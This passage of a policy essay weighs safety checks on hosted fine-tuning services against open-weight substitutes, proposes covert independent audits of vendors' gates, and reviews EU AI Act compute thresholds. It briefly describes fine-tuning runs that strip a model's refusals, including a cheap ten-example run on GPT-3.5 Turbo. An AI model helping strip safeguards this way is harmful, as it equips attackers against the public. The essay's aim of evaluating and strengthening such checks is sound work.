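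### Open-weight models and private tuning

Customers and attackers can also avoid vendors' checks by tuning an open-weight model on machines they own or rent. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, makes this much cheaper than retraining the whole model.

How much a gate achieves then depends partly on how much better the hosted models that customers can tune are than open-weight ones. These tunable models are often not the newest. OpenAI's were from April 2025, and Microsoft's restricted GPT-5 was from August 2025. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6, reached Foundry in May 2026, and Microsoft advertises DeepSeek V4 for its competitive reasoning and coding.

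These open-weight models came out about a year after the models that most OpenAI customers could fine-tune. Newer models aren't always better, but it's hard to argue that safety-checking fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 keeps a uniquely powerful tool away from attackers. The argument is stronger for GPT-5 and would be stronger still for a newer hosted model that no open-weight model can match.

Let s be the share of blocked attackers who switch to a privately tuned open model, and let c be the ratio of the harm they do with it to the harm they would have done with the hosted one. Blocking a harmful model then prevents 1 − sc of its harm. In the earlier example, the gate caught 45 harmful models and wrongly rejected 199 harmless ones. The table assumes that all 45 came from attackers, that a false rejection causes a loss of L, and that a missed harmful model is 100 times as bad.

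| Attackers who switch (s) | Harm with the open model (c) | Harm prevented | After subtracting false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 3,825L | 3,626L |
| 80% | 90% | 1,260L | 1,061L |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | −199L |

On an optimistic view, a gate remains worthwhile even if most attackers find a substitute. With these numbers, and leaving out the cost of testing, attackers would have to cause about 96% of the blocked harm by other means before false rejections outweighed the benefit. Many criminals don't know how to tune a model or don't want the trouble, and a hosted service gives them a working model without any hardware.

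In the pessimistic case, one skilled person can tune an open model to remove its refusals and publish the result. Anyone can then download it, so s could be close to 100% even if few attackers know how to train a model. For harms that an ordinary open model can do well, such as writing fraudulent emails, c could also be close to 100%. A strict gate would then inconvenience honest customers and barely hinder attackers.

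Accidental harm is a better reason to keep a gate. If 15 of the 45 harmful models were harmful by accident, and their owners repaired them after a rejection, the gate would prevent 1,500L of harm even if every attacker found a perfect substitute. That is well above the 199L cost of false rejections.

A rejection can push an honest customer to tune a model privately. That model may no longer refuse harmful requests, and no one will test it unless the customer does. A provider can reduce this risk by telling rejected customers that a model tuned elsewhere on the same data may have the same problem.

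### What a common minimum could require

A shared standard would remove the advantage of checking less, at least among vendors that host the models. It should specify what a release gate must achieve and leave the method to the vendor. If it specified the method instead, a vendor could comply by running a long test that catches very little.

For example, an independent tester could secretly send each vendor 50 tuning jobs that it knows are harmful, and require the vendor to catch at least 41. A vendor that catches 90% of harmful jobs would pass about 98% of the time, while one that catches 70% would pass 4% of the time. The test would also need harmless jobs, because a vendor could catch all 50 harmful ones by rejecting every job.

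Most of the cost of testing a gate comes from measuring false rejections. Each job would cost $32 for a three-checkpoint evaluation, plus 23 cents for training on a small file. Telling a 2% false-rejection rate from a 4% rate requires 1,100 harmless jobs, which would cost about $36,000 per gate, compared with about $1,600 for the 50 harmful ones. Vendors could share a set of harmless jobs to save on preparing it, but each would still have to run the jobs itself.

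The tester would also need the vendors' permission. OpenAI warns that repeated policy violations can lead it to cut off an entire organization's access, and 50 deliberately harmful uploads would look like an attack. But a vendor that recognized the tester's account could check those jobs more carefully than other customers', so the tester should submit them through several ordinary accounts that only a small group at the vendor knows about.

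European law doesn't provide such a standard yet. Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model can become the legal provider of the modified version. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens only if the change is significant. As a guide, a change is significant if it uses more than a third as much computing as training the original model did.

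Customers of a closed model often can't find out or estimate that number. In that case, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

Ordinary tuning uses far less computing. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token. The first two rows below assume a model with 100 billion parameters. The third assumes that $5,000 buys 2,000 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Azure pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when they reach $5,000, but customers can resume them without a further limit.

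| Tuning job | Calculations | Share of the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, 45,000 training tokens | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | Less than a millionth |
| $500 job, 100 million training tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2% |
| $5,000 reinforcement job | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 9% |

So almost no customer of a hosted service would become the provider of a new general-purpose model. A customer that did would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting it and summarizing the new training data. If the modified model had systemic risk, the customer would also have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

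The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to whether the tuning has made it dangerous. In 2023, a fine-tuning run on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. A threshold based on computing spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also misses runs like this one, which cause the problem that release checks are meant to catch.

The Act can also apply to a customer because of how it uses the model. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk AI system. Once the rules for those systems apply, the company will have to manage the risks and test the tool, however little computing it used. These duties fall on that company and don't require the fine-tuning vendor to test every customer's model.

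The Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, which could plausibly include the risk that customers use the developer's own tuning service to remove the model's safeguards. This would be the Act's most direct way to require a minimum safety check before release. It would apply to a few large developers, so a vendor that tunes smaller open-weight models could still compete by checking less.
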